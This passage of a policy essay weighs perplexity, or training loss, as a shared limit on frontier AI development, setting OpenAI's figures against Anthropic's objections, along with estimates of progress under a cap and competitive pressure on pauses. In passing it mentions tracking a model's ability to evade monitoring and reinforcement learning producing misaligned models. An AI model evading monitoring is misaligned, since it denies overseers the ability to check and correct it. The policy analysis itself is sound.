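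OpenAI suggests perplexity as the yardstick, a measure of how well a model predicts text that is related to training loss. For example, a model might assign probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the correct tokens in a three-token text. The product of these is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4. The model did as well as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time, so its perplexity is 4. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

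OpenAI reports the loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the company's figures.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical chance given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
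| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | About 50% |

These small differences multiply over a passage. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a typical 20-token passage about 20 times as likely under the model (e^(0.15 × 20)). If the companies set their first limit at 0.70, a developer whose model reached it would have to stop there until the developer had shown adequate safeguards.

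Perplexity has practical advantages as a measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's figures shows competitors more clearly where the company stands. That disadvantages OpenAI, but Anthropic would need this kind of information to apply its promises about rivals. A developer can also measure perplexity before reinforcement learning begins, so a limit on it could stop work much earlier than a review of the finished model could. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), considers it a good candidate for one of several measures.

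### What perplexity misses

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but argued that loss works better as a research tool than as a limit because it doesn't reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning.

凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Epoch's index, a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the later reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that o3's loss was roughly the same as GPT-4o's. At the index's recent average of 14 points a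 year, the 22 points between them would be about 19 months of progress that would not have counted toward a limit on loss.

Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure. A company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. If companies reported loss per token, the choice of tokens could also change the result. A model with a loss of 0.76 would score 0.91, the same as GPT-4, if it predicted the same text equally well in a sixth fewer tokens. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would fix the problem with tokens, but it wouldn't prevent deliberate changes to training.

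Lastly, he objects that a limit on pretraining, though meant to make development safer, would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models, ability at a fixed perplexity has grown about 52 percent as fast as the best models' ability (plausible range 35 to 75 percent). If the same held for the leading companies, a limit would reduce the yearly gain on Epoch's index from 14 points to between 5 and 10. Ivanov is unsure that it would, especially since companies unable to improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. He therefore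 treats halving the pace as the most a limit could achieve.

A limit that halved the pace would still be valuable if it gave people time to improve safeguards. The objections apply to using loss alone, but Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Together, these measures are harder to game than loss alone, because a company that hid its progress in pretraining would still have to hide the finished model's abilities. They are also harder for rivals to verify, since testing whether a model can evade monitoring requires far more access than reading a loss figure.

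### Release decisions under the same pressure

Developers still face competition when each release is approved separately. By the time reviewers examine a finished model, customers may be waiting and a rival may have announced a launch. Anthropic loosened its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. When David Robinson left OpenAI, he complained that launches followed one another too quickly for proper care. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, which mainly governs individual models, also lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The company must first confirm that the danger has changed, and acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

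However, competition puts more pressure on a commitment to stop development than on a commitment to delay a release. A company that delays a release loses sales, but its researchers can still use the model and train the next one. A company that stops development also falls behind in ability. At a rate of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, it would lose about half a point of progress in a two-week stop and 14 points in a one-year stop, nearly three times the margin by which Fable 5.2 beat the previous record. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 each lasted about two weeks or less, although its largest planned run waited longer. Anthropic's old policy could have required a stop of a year or more, and the company withdrew it before that happened.

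Companies are more likely to keep a rule that delays one release than one that halts a whole program, but delaying a release prevents less harm because the model remains in use inside the company. A regulator could make stops during development more credible by keeping each one short and applying it to all the leading developers at once. Serious dangers might require longer stops, which the regulator would need legal power to enforce, since no company has yet shown that it will accept one voluntarily.
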